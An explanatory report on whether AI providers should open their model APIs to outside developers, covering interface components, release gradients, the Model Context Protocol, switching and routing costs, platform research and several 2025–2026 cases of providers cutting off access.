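# Should AI providers open their model interfaces to third parties? Openness, safety and control of misuse

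## What can a provider open, and to whom?

Most of the strongest AI models, including OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers that their makers control. Outsiders reach them through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to a model and receive results. The provider, the company that builds a model and offers access to it, decides which functions the API has, who may call them and on what terms. Third-party developers, the people or firms that build products on models they do not own, can use only what the provider exposes.

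Developers ask providers for more functions, on terms that apply to everyone, so that they can build what they like and change suppliers freely. Others worry that every added function also helps people who want to do harm and makes them harder for the provider to stop. Both positions depend on which parts of the interface a provider would open, and a single request involves most of those parts.

### One request, from a coding assistant to a model and back

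A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without the provider. The model takes in and puts out tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words.

Codex CLI is an OpenAI coding assistant that runs on the user's own computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens when a user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Codex sends the model general instructions on how to work, a list of tools the model can call (to run a command, update a plan or search the web), and a series of messages. In order, the messages give the rules on which folders Codex may write to and when it must ask permission, the user's standing instructions, the current folder, and the user's request.

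OpenAI's server turns the package into a prompt before the model runs. Every message has a role, and the roles rank in descending order: system, developer, user, assistant. The server sets the order of the opening items and writes the system message, while the developer supplies the tools and instructions.

The first response contains a summary of the model's reasoning and a tool call, a structured request to run the command that prints the README. The model cannot run anything itself, so Codex runs the command on the user's machine, adds the file's text to everything it has sent so far, and sends it all again. This loop may repeat hundreds of times before the model produces an ordinary message that the diagram is in place and control returns to the user.

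So the user has the files, the commands and the loop, while OpenAI keeps the weights, the system message and the full reasoning. The user can also run Codex without OpenAI's servers by pointing it at any other server that accepts requests in the same format, which is why InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the program as not tied to a particular model.

### The parts a provider can expose

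At minimum, the interface accepts text and returns text. Everything beyond that is a component, meaning a separately usable part of the service, and the provider can offer or withhold each one.

Instructions let a developer turn a general model into a particular product. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its APIs, describes developer messages as instructions that the model should follow whatever the user writes. The provider receives their full text. Where the developer keeps the instructions matters, because a prompt in the developer's own code remains available if the provider closes its storage service. OpenAI let developers store reusable prompts on its servers, but set 30 November 2026 as the end of that service and told developers to move the text into their own code.

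Token probabilities are more technical. Before it picks each token, a model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z*, and the probability of that token is

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

A developer can ask the API for the logarithm of this probability for each token in the answer. A value of −0.1 means that the model gave the token about a 90 percent chance. The developer can also add a number between −100 and 100 to a token's score before the model chooses a token. Adding 1 multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7, and subtracting 100 effectively bans it. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, one developer describes using the probabilities as a rough measure of confidence when sorting items into categories, with the model's reasoning switched off. The provider decides which models return them. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message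 saying they are unavailable for reasoning models. These are users' reports, but OpenAI's reference page also says that parameter support differs from model to model.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI leaves this text out of the API's output but charges customers for it. In an example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, 128 of 148 output tokens were reasoning. Developers can set how much effort the model spends. In Codex, they also receive a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted copy that they send back with the next request. Only OpenAI's server can decrypt that copy, so developers cannot check the summary against the original. Anyone who runs OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights are open to download, can see the raw reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises against showing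 it to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions.

With tool calling, the developer describes a function and the model fills in a request to use it. The developer's program decides whether to carry out the request, and OpenAI recommends checking it first, since the model may produce invalid requests or invent parameters. The provider sees the descriptions, the requests and any results the developer sends back, but it cannot see or stop what the tool does in between. On the user's side, Codex confines its own command tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but Bolin notes that tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits. A provider has more control over a tool it runs itself, such as OpenAI's web search, because it can withdraw the tool.

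Either the provider or the developer's software can store a conversation's history. If a developer refers to an earlier response by its number, OpenAI's server supplies the earlier conversation, including the reasoning. Codex instead resends the history each time, partly so that it works for customers who have chosen zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps their decryption key but not their data. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, saves each session as plain text on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, and loads the start of a memory file into every new session. Plain text can be moved to another provider's model. But when a conversation grows too long, OpenAI's API can compress it into an encrypted item that the developer stores but no rival's model can read.

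Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on examples the customer chooses. The altered model stays on the provider's servers. Fine-tuning affects safety more directly than any other component because it can override a closed model's guardrails even when the customer means no harm, as *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out. OpenAI is closing its self-serve version in steps. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organizations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it dropped those that had not used a tuned model for 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers can no longer start new fine-tuning jobs. Existing tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base model.

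The last thing a provider can open is its agent software, the program around a model that lets it use tools and carry out tasks with many steps, which Anthropic calls the harness. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a development kit that lets other firms build Claude Code's agent loop into their own products and set its tools, permissions and spending limits. A provider cannot recall copies of an open-source agent program like Codex, but the program does nothing without a model. Hosted agent products are easier to shut down, and OpenAI set the same closing date for its Agent Builder as for its stored prompts.

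Some powers apply to all these parts. A provider can monitor traffic through its API, slow it down and block an account at any time. OpenAI also lets developers label each end user with a scrambled identifier, so that it can trace a policy breach to one person without learning their name. When OpenAI retires a model, it gives customers at least six months' notice for a generally available model, at least three months for a specialized variant and perhaps two weeks for a preview, or less if safety or compliance requires it.

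### Who is asking

*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) distinguishes an access style, such as chat, fine-tuning or inspection of the weights, from an access regime, which is the set of styles a company grants to different groups. In the paper's example, a government safety institute gets the weights, trusted researchers get fine-tuning through an API, and the public gets a chat window. Calling such a model open or closed would leave out who gets which kind of access.

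Application developers are the ordinary customers. They want functions that give them enough control to adapt the model to their product, and an interface that will still be available next year.

Resellers and gateways stand between the provider and other customers, which puts the provider one step further from the person who typed the request. A reseller, often a cloud company, offers the provider's model through its own service, while a gateway passes requests on to many different models through one interface. Blocking the gateway's account cuts off all of its customers, so to block a single offender, the provider needs the gateway to pass on some identifier.

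Rival laboratories can buy the same access as anyone else, and their requests may look the same, but they can use the answers to train a competing model (distillation). A firm may be both a product developer and a rival if it sells a product built on a provider's model while training its own.

Researchers and auditors want to find out how a model works or fails. Some need more access than any commercial customer, because interpretability research, the study of a model's internal computations, often requires the weights. Solaiman and her co-authors warn that a provider giving access only to researchers from selected fields may miss contributions it did not foresee, and that there is no sharp line between research access and commercial use.

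Providers already vary access by applicant. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Changelog* announced two tiers of Daybreak, its programme for approved security defenders. Both tiers cover only work that the system's owner has explicitly authorized.

### Open interface, open weights, open protocol

An open interface lets any developer use a model on published terms while the model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can still monitor, limit or close the interface. With open weights, users can download the model and run it unmonitored, and the provider cannot take it back. An open protocol is a published format for messages between programs. One example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which both Codex and Claude Code use to connect to outside tools. Anyone can build on MCP, but doing so does not give them access to a model.

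The three can occur separately. Codex is an open-source program that uses a published message format to reach models whose weights OpenAI keeps.

### The gradient of release

The usual map of these options comes from Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, drew it from systems that developers had made public between 2018 and 2022. It has six levels:

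- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system, or perhaps even knows of it.
- Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps and studies the risks in between. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.
- Hosted: people use the model through a website or chat program and can do little except type and read.
- Cloud or API: other programs can call the model, and the provider can track activity and limit the rate of requests.
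- Downloadable: users get the weights but not every other component, such as the training data.
- Fully open: everything is available, including the training data.

More open access makes outside audits and community research easier, but it also makes misuse harder to control. A system can move along the gradient over time. OpenAI moved its image generator DALL·E 2 from hosted to API access after seven months. A system can also become more open before its provider intends. Stability AI planned to host its image model Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, but they leaked 12 days into the hosted phase.

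Providers can separately choose whether to gate access, admitting only selected people. Gates work better for hosted models, where the provider can revoke access, than for downloads, which an approved user can pass to someone else. Solaiman considers the API level favourable for structured access, which lets people use or study a model only through an interface that limits what they can do and learn.

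The gradient is awkward to use in a debate about interfaces because most of the choices described above fall inside one level, the API level. OpenAI's first GPT-3 interface, which allowed only queries, and a later one with fine-tuning both belong there, although they give a developer very different powers. Solaiman herself says that the framework does not capture every component.

### Available is not the same as usable

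A developer can release a component that hardly anyone can use. *Beyond Release*, by Solaiman and colleagues, therefore considers three aspects of access: resourcing (whether people can pay for the component and run it), technical usability (whether they can operate it with the skills and tools they have) and utility (whether it does what they need, for example in their language).

Their comparison of four leading models of early 2025 illustrates this with prices. Running Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model, on one's own hardware took at least eight specialized processors, costing about $200,000, even in a reduced-precision version. DeepSeek v3, also open-weight, needed about $256,000 of equipment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's weights were closed, but using it cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so a 10,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer cost less than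 five cents. The closed model was therefore more accessible to a student or a small firm. Many users also reached the open-weight models through an API, and the host could then monitor them much as a closed provider would.

A simple chat window also helps people with harmful aims and few technical skills, and a growing user base makes monitoring more expensive. The framework lists benefits and risks for each variable but doesn't measure them, so it can help identify what to examine but can't be used to determine whether widening access in a given case does more good than harm.

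Paris and Rismani (2025) make a similar point more generally in *When Openness Fails*. They distinguish the properties of a release, such as a licence or downloadable weights, from the actions it allows and the effects people hope for, such as autonomy. In their hypothetical example, speakers of a minority dialect have the legal right to adapt a language model made for them, but may lack the computers, the money for upkeep or even the knowledge that they are allowed to. The same distinction applies to interfaces. Published terms are a property, and they help a developer little if six months later the provider closes the function they cover.

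The table shows how control divides for a hosted model, going by OpenAI's and Anthropic's products in late 2026.

| Component | What the developer controls | What the provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which model to call | Runs it, sees requests, can limit, block or retire it |
| Instructions | The text, if kept in the developer's own code | Its own higher-ranking system message |
| Token probabilities | Reading and adjusting them, where available | Which models return them |
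| Reasoning text | Level of effort; sees at most a summary | The full text and how much of it to show |
| Tool calling | Which tools exist and whether to run a request | Tools on its own servers; sees requests and returned results |
| Stored memory | Records on the developer's machine | Records on its servers and encrypted items |
| Fine-tuning | The training examples | The tuned model, new training jobs, the retirement date |
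| Agent software | A local copy, its tools and permissions | Hosted agent products and the model behind a local copy |

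## What do developers gain when they can choose and combine models and components?

Developers who ask for open interfaces hope to change suppliers more cheaply, use a different model for each task, keep working when one supplier fails, and build products that the provider would not have built itself. Each of these benefits can occur without the others. Most measurements of them come from older industries, such as handheld computers and web services. The evidence for AI consists of list prices, a few test results and the histories of individual companies.

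### The cost of changing suppliers

A developer who moves a product to another provider's model has to rewrite the program's requests in the new format, adjust the instructions, reconnect the tools and test everything again. The current provider can take advantage of the cost of this work by raising its prices. If moving a product costs $60,000 and the developer expects to run it for another two years, the provider can raise the monthly bill by up to $2,500 before the developer would save money by leaving.

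The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), which works on ways for people to move their data between online services, worries about this for all businesses building on language models. DTI's *The future of AI hinges on data portability and APIs* (2025) proposes that providers align the formats and policies of their APIs and let users take their conversations with them. Neither step would require a provider to reveal how its model works. *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (Trivedi and Meysenburg, 2024) goes further and counts open standards for switching between models as one of five attributes of an open model, along with open code, open licences, and disclosure of a model's inputs and expected threats. It cites the early internet, which was open to newcomers until a few large companies dominated it, partly because openness was not a priority.

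Common formats remove only part of the work of switching models, though. Two models can respond differently to the same instructions, so the developer still has to test the product on the new one. DTI similarly cautions that a different model may draw different conclusions from the same conversation history.

### How the Model Context Protocol works

Standardization has advanced furthest in the connections between AI applications and outside services. Without a common format, developers need a separate connector for each pairing, so ten applications and twenty services could require 200 connectors. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, each application needs one client and each service needs one server, so the same example requires 30 programs.

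Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to summarize a project's open bug reports on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code.

1. GitHub, or anyone else, writes an MCP server. This is a program that sits in front of GitHub's own API and describes the functions it offers, such as listing bug reports, and the details each function needs.
2. The user connects the assistant to the server, signs in and decides what the assistant may do. GitHub issues a digital token that limits the assistant to those permissions.
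3. The assistant asks the server for its list of functions and passes the list to the model together with the user's request.
4. The model picks a function and fills in the details. The assistant sends this to the server, which makes an ordinary call to GitHub's API and returns the bug reports.
5. The assistant adds the reports to the prompt, and the model writes the summary.

The server works the same way whichever company made the model, so a developer can replace the model without changing the connection to GitHub. A small firm can also use connectors that others have written.

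In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) counted well over 5,000 MCP servers and hundreds of applications that could use them by August 2025. OpenAI and Google had also announced support. The number of servers shows how many people have built connectors, but not how much the connectors are used. For work that repeats the same steps, ordinary code may be more efficient than a model that chooses a tool every time. The protocol makes sign-in optional, and connected tools bring their own security risks.

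In December 2025 Anthropic transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software projects. The existing maintainers continued to make the technical decisions. The transfer makes it harder for one provider to change the protocol to suit its own products, but each provider still decides which of its products support MCP and what they expose through it.

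### Would open protocols keep the market competitive?

Moure and colleagues believe that control over context will decide who wins the AI market. Context here means the information about a user or project that makes an AI application useful, such as past conversations, files, code and preferences. They claim that models are becoming interchangeable, which would leave companies to compete on context instead. They argue that an application with more context gives better answers, which attract more users, who supply more context. A user who leaves would have to start again with an application that has no information about them.

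An open protocol weakens this advantage by letting a competing application reach the same information, but only if the companies that hold the information allow it. The owners of services such as Slack, the workplace chat program, decide what their APIs expose. Salesforce, which owns Slack, and the software companies Atlassian and Notion restricted access by Glean, a firm that searches across a company's workplace data, while launching competing products. Companies that make AI applications also withhold information. In 2025, OpenAI did not let outside developers read what ChatGPT remembered about a user, even if the user agreed.

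Moure and colleagues therefore want the largest platforms and the major AI providers to open their APIs to accredited developers for free. With the user's consent, a developer could read the data the user had supplied or generated and the service's inferences about the user, including AI memory. Applications could also get permission to act for the user, for example by sending an email or arranging a meeting.

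They cite banking as a precedent. European Union law requires banks to give licensed outside firms free access to core account data and payment functions. In the United States, banks and financial technology firms developed a voluntary standard for sharing data, which covered 660 types of data and 114 million customer connections by 2025. This shows that companies can share sensitive data on a large scale, but not whether customers got cheaper or better services as a result. Bank records are also much more uniform than the contents of someone's conversations and files. Their shorter article, *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* (2025), also lists protections that MCP did not yet provide, such as end-to-end encryption and permissions for individual topics.

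The argument's weakest premise is that models are interchangeable. Moure and colleagues cite Kimi K2, a freely available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as evidence against OpenAI's lead. But they also cite Anthropic's temporary decision to cut off the coding application Windsurf from direct access to Claude as a sign that providers resist openness. That decision would have mattered little to Windsurf if other models had been just as good. Where one model is clearly better at a task, developers may accept lock-in to get it.

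Open protocols also don't guarantee competition. Anyone can write a web browser or an email program, because both use open protocols, yet Google came to lead both markets. Moure and colleagues attribute Google's lead to better products and the links between its services, and they accept that MCP may strengthen the leading chatbots by connecting them to more tools. MCP connects a model to outside services but doesn't open any of the model's own functions, such as token probabilities or fine-tuning.

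### Memory and session state

Even when an API is open to everyone, developers can't take everything they need to another provider. For example, another provider's model can't use OpenAI's encrypted reasoning or compressed conversations. According to Mozilla AI's *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* (2026), Anthropic and Google also encrypt their models' reasoning.

The article cites a test by OpenAI to show how much this hidden state can matter. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model works out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent at first. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning from one turn to the next and automatically compressed long histories, the score rose to 38.3 percent, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. A developer who gives up these features to stay independent may therefore get worse results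 and pay more.

Developers who switch providers probably lose less than this difference suggests. OpenAI compared its model with and without stored reasoning, but didn't compare its encrypted records with notes that a developer could keep in plain text. Another provider may also offer similar features for new tasks. Developers lose the most when they switch in the middle of a long task, because the new model receives the conclusions reached so far but not the reasoning behind them. Once a task is over, its hidden reasoning is of little use.

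Long-term memory is different because it becomes more valuable over time. If the provider stores it, the developer may be unable to search, correct or export individual facts, and a second model can't use them. Mozilla AI recommends that developers keep the main record themselves and treat the provider's version as a temporary aid to performance. Mozilla AI has a commercial interest in this advice because it is building a product for managing several models. Moure and colleagues suggest a memory server that the user chooses and that many applications can read and update through MCP. Such servers already existed in 2025, but developers had not agreed on what the servers should store or how users should give consent. DTI started with something simpler, a common format for conversation histories, which it worked on with the AI company Inflection.

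### Sending each request to a suitable model

Many products receive both easy and hard requests. A customer service program might look up opening hours in one message and resolve a disputed bill in the next. Developers can save money by sending the easy requests to a cheaper model, a practice called routing.

In early 2025, a request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost 4.5 cents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a product received 100,000 such requests a month, using that model for all of them would cost $4,500. If a second model cost a tenth as much and could handle 80 percent of the requests, sending those to it would reduce the total to $1,260, a saving of 72 percent. Prices have changed since then, but the percentage saved depends only on the ratio between the two prices and the share of requests the cheaper model can handle.

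| Method | Calculation | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive model for everything | 100,000 × $0.045 | $4,500 |
| Sort requests first | 80,000 × $0.0045 + 20,000 × $0.045 | $1,260 |
| Try the cheap model first, then repeat the hard requests | 100,000 × $0.0045 + 20,000 × $0.045 | $1,350 |

Sorting the requests saves 72 percent, minus whatever the sorting costs. But the cheap model will sometimes get a request wrong that the expensive one would have got right. Each request sent to the cheap model saves 4.05 cents. If a wrong answer costs $2 in staff time, the saving disappears once the cheap model makes about two more mistakes per hundred requests than the expensive one. Routing therefore suits work in which mistakes are rare, cheap or easy to detect. For instance, a program can check whether a date is in the right format, but it can't easily check legal advice.

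A developer can do this with a single provider, which may sell both a cheap and an expensive model. Access to several providers helps further if another company's model is cheaper still or better at a particular kind of task. It also lets the developer respond when prices change. But switching providers mid-conversation loses the encrypted reasoning, so routing whole tasks is easier than routing single steps.

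Some successful products combine models from several providers. Moure and colleagues cite Perplexity, an AI search service, and Cursor, a program for writing code, which both let users choose between models. Cursor's annual recurring revenue grew from zero to more than $100 million in 18 months. Developers can also use OpenRouter, a gateway, to switch models automatically according to price or features. These examples show demand for products built this way, but Cursor's revenue also reflects everything else its customers like about the program.

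### Products the provider would not have built

Outside developers far outnumber the people a provider could employ, and they know about problems the provider has never encountered. In *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, Boudreau (2010) measured what outside developers add by studying 21 handheld computer systems, the forerunners of smartphones, from 1990 to 2004. The owner of an operating system could give independent hardware makers access to it so that they could build their own devices around it, and could also give up some control over the system itself.

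Boudreau found that greater access increased the rate at which new devices appeared by as much as fivefold, depending on the degree of access and how the owner provided it. Giving up control as well increased the rate further, but this effect was about ten times smaller. An open interface to an AI model resembles granting access without giving up control, because developers can build on the model while the provider continues to run it. Boudreau's result suggests that a provider could encourage many new products without releasing the weights. However, he counted new devices, and more devices aren't necessarily better ones.

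Openness may help less with changes that affect a whole system. In *Does Opening a Platform Stimulate Innovation?*, an earlier working paper on the same industry, Boudreau found that such innovations benefited from tight, integrated control. Boudreau's *Platform Boundary Choices & Governance* (2017) found that most successful platform owners in early mobile computing opened up to outside developers while continuing to coordinate the system as a whole.

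Web services are a closer comparison because companies there opened actual APIs. Amazon launched one in 2002 that let other websites show its product listings. More than 25,000 people used it in the first year, and Amazon's own developers often preferred it to their internal tools. That experience led Amazon to look for other internal services it could sell, such as data storage and computing power. By 2020 this business was earning over $46 billion a year.

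Amazon could be an exception, so Benzell, Hersh and Van Alstyne (2023), in *How APIs Create Growth by Inverting the Firm*, looked at a much larger group. Their sample has 4,647 companies listed on US stock markets, 177 of which opened a public API, with quarterly figures from 2007 to 2020. They estimated the equation

log(MV_it) = β·API_it + a_i + g_t + ε_it.

Here MV is the market value of company *i* in quarter *t*, and API is 1 if the company has a public API and 0 if not. The term *a* captures lasting differences between companies, *g* captures events that affect all companies in a quarter, and ε is the remaining variation. β therefore measures how much more companies grew in value after opening an API than companies that did not open one.

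The estimate for β is 0.387, which the three economists describe as additional growth of 38.7 percent over 16 years, but a difference of 0.387 in the logarithm is an increase of about 47 percent. Two years after opening an API, a company was worth 12.9 percent more than comparable companies. Companies that opened an API before 2012 gained more (β = 0.75) than those that did so later (β = 0.26).

Outside developers seem to account for much of the gain. Every 100 additional developers working with a company's APIs were associated with a 1.75 percent higher market value, and APIs without listed developers brought no significant benefit. Companies that used APIs only internally showed no clear gain either, but there were only 34 of them, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

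A company that opens an API may already be growing in value. In this sample, market values began to rise about half a year before the recorded opening date, possibly because the directory that supplied the dates listed some APIs late. Benzell and colleagues therefore also compared each adopter with a weighted mix of other companies that had grown at the same rate beforehand. They again found a gain in market value, but the plausible range was about 8 to 300 percent. Another test used cases where a company restricted or closed a popular API, which changed how central other companies' APIs were to the network. A company that became more central by one standard deviation gained 12.5 to 15.1 percent in value. Mulesoft and Apigee, which sell API software, paid for part of the research.

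The study also found that in the two years after a company opened an API, the odds of a breach by a malicious insider were almost seven times as high as before. This category includes outsiders who use stolen credentials, and the estimate is based on only 44 events. Neither hacks nor breaches overall changed significantly, although Benzell and colleagues write in their introduction that hacking increased. These breaches exposed the companies' own data, which is a different problem from people using an AI model to do harm.

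### When a supplier fails or withdraws a function

These figures measure the value of the company that opened the API, so they are weak evidence of how outside developers fared. Developers who depend on another company's API are in a weaker position. For instance, Amazon could see what its partners sold and started to compete with them in 3 percent of their top-selling products. An API can also get worse or disappear. Of the 40 APIs most central to the network in the study by Benzell and colleagues, one shut down completely, two gave way to similar replacements and five lost significant functions.

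A second supplier offers some protection against outages. If a model is available 99 percent of the time, a product that depends on it is out of service for about seven hours a month. If the product can switch to another model that is equally reliable, and the two fail independently, both will be down at once for about four minutes a month. They may not fail independently, because two providers can rent servers from the same cloud company. A gateway that makes switching easy can also fail.

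For a backup model to work when it is needed, the developer must already have tested the instructions and tools on it and kept a readable copy of the data. A chatbot that answers simple questions can switch within seconds, but a product that depends on a fine-tuned model needs a second fine-tuned model. Model withdrawals usually leave more time than outages. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, so developers have time to move if another company sells an equivalent.

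### Does the evidence from other industries apply to AI?

Companies that share data or a software function can usually serve another user at very little cost. Benzell and colleagues see this as one of the main reasons why open platforms grow so fast. AI providers can't add users as cheaply because their models need expensive hardware to answer each request, but they can cover the cost of additional use by charging for each token. A more serious difference is that a competitor can train its own model on the answers it buys. A map service that opens its API faces less risk that customers will use its output to build a replacement.

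The best results in AI may also depend on close integration between the model and the software around it. Mozilla AI notes that providers train their models to work with their own agent software, and that these models often do worse with general-purpose alternatives. This fits Boudreau's finding about innovations that affect a whole system. Developers who combine components from several suppliers may therefore have more choice but a less capable product.

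Finally, the study of web APIs compared companies that had opened an API with companies that had not, whereas AI providers already sell access to their models and developers are mostly asking for additional functions. Boudreau's study is more relevant because it compared different degrees of access, but it concerned hardware makers and operating systems. OpenAI's gradual closure of fine-tuning could provide more direct evidence, because new, inactive and active customers lose access at different times. Researchers could compare similar products across these groups to estimate how much developers lose when a provider withdraws a component, but they would need to account for the most committed users keeping access longest.

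## When have providers cut off access, and why?

In six widely reported cases between June 2025 and December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withdrew access from developers or rivals, or announced that they would. All six involved coding tools or other agent software, which both providers also sell.

How a cutoff affected users depended on how they paid for the model. The maker of a coding tool can buy capacity from the provider and include it in the tool's subscription, which the companies call first-party access. Users can instead enter a key from their own account with the provider and pay it for each token. Some tools also let users log in with a flat-rate subscription, such as Anthropic's monthly Claude plans. A provider can close one of these routes and leave the others open.

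### Anthropic and Windsurf

In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was negotiating to pay up to $3 billion for Windsurf, whose code editor offered Claude alongside other models. Anthropic launched Claude 4 the same month without giving Windsurf direct access. Windsurf's competitors Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it from the first day, according to The American Bazaar (2025). In early June, Anthropic also withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's first-party capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with less than a week's notice.

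Windsurf removed these models from its free plan and from trials of its paid plan. Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* reports that it also discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to relieve the shortage. Users with their own Anthropic key could still use Claude in Windsurf, including the new Claude Sonnet 4.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). The main one was OpenAI's expected purchase of Windsurf. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. He added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. But neither OpenAI nor Windsurf had confirmed a sale, and Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed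 out that Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew.

OpenAI's talks with Windsurf then collapsed, according to VentureBeat. Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought Windsurf in July and told its staff that the editor now had full access to the latest Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 became available to everyone on Windsurf's Pro and Teams plans, according to TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025).

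The timing fits Kaplan's main reason better, though Anthropic may have found more computing capacity in those few weeks. Cognition's own coding agent competes with Claude Code, so Anthropic apparently objected to supplying OpenAI rather than to supplying a competing coding tool.

### Anthropic and two rival laboratories

Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's API access that week because OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms, which barred customers from using Claude to build competing products or train competing models. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety tests. An Anthropic spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5.

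OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard practice and that its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. This exception is hard to apply because requests that test a model and requests that help build its competitor can look alike. The companies' public statements did not establish how much of OpenAI's use was for each purpose.

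In January 2026 engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor. Tony Wu, a co-founder of xAI, told staff in a memo that Cursor had attributed this to a new Anthropic policy towards major competitors. Wu expected the loss to make his team less productive, but also to push xAI to build its own coding tools. The engineers could still use other companies' models in Cursor. Anthropic had blocked one company from using Claude through Cursor without cutting off Cursor's other customers.

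The two companies still did business despite the ban. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February and by May was renting a large amount of computing capacity to Anthropic, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

### Claude subscriptions in other companies' software

The next two cases affected individual subscribers. Anthropic's plans include generous use of Claude Code for a fixed monthly price, whereas the API charges for every token. Some third-party agents, including the open-source coding agent OpenCode, let subscribers use their plans outside Claude Code by identifying themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code.

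Anthropic began blocking such logins in January 2026, without notice. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the company had tightened its protection against programs posing as its own. He said these programs produced unusual traffic without the diagnostic data Claude Code sends, so Anthropic could not easily help users whose requests failed. The new checks also banned some accounts by mistake, and Anthropic restored them. Users could still connect OpenCode to Claude with an API key and pay by the token. OpenCode responded by adding support for ChatGPT subscriptions, which OpenAI allowed.

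In April Anthropic applied the rule to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer and can work around the clock. Anthropic told subscribers one day in advance that their plans would no longer cover it. They could keep using OpenClaw with Claude if they bought extra usage or used an API key, and Anthropic gave them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said Anthropic had not built the subscriptions for the way people used such tools and was giving priority to customers of its own products and API.

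A small share of heavy users can make a flat-price subscription unprofitable. As a simplified example, suppose a plan costs $100 a month, an ordinary subscriber uses $60 of computing, and a subscriber who runs an agent all day uses $600. If one subscriber in twenty runs such an agent, the average cost is $87 and the plan makes money. If one in ten does, the average rises to $114 and the provider loses $14 per subscriber.

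Anthropic's plans already limit how much each customer may use, whichever program sends the requests. But a provider sets such limits expecting most people to stay well below them, and an agent that never stops will reach them regularly. A program can also increase the computing needed for the same work by repeatedly changing the beginning of the prompt, which prevents the provider from reusing the parts its servers have already processed.

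Independent evidence indicates that Anthropic was short of capacity. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that by May 2026 the company had struggled with capacity for months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that month that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen closer to eightyfold.

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, instead accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed software and then locking out the open-source version. Steinberger had joined OpenAI in February, so he had an interest in the dispute too. Both explanations may be right. Capacity and price explain why Anthropic stopped subsidizing heavy use, but keeping the subsidy for its own agent software also gave that software a price advantage over every competitor.

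### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor attracted programmers partly because it let them choose between models from several companies. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, and completed the purchase on 14 August. By then Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit had released a model together, Grok 4.5.

On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end the contract under which it supplied models to Cursor. It proposed to cut off access on 12 November, which gave the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor could keep offering its existing OpenAI models until then but would not get new ones, including Astra, OpenAI's most capable model.

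OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Both businesses now belonged to SpaceX. OpenAI could cancel only within a limited period after Cursor changed hands, so it had little time to see how the new owner would behave.

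Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" and that the two companies were talking. He said OpenAI accounted for about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic, as quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Most of Cursor's work would therefore have continued, but developers who relied on OpenAI's models would have had to change their routines.

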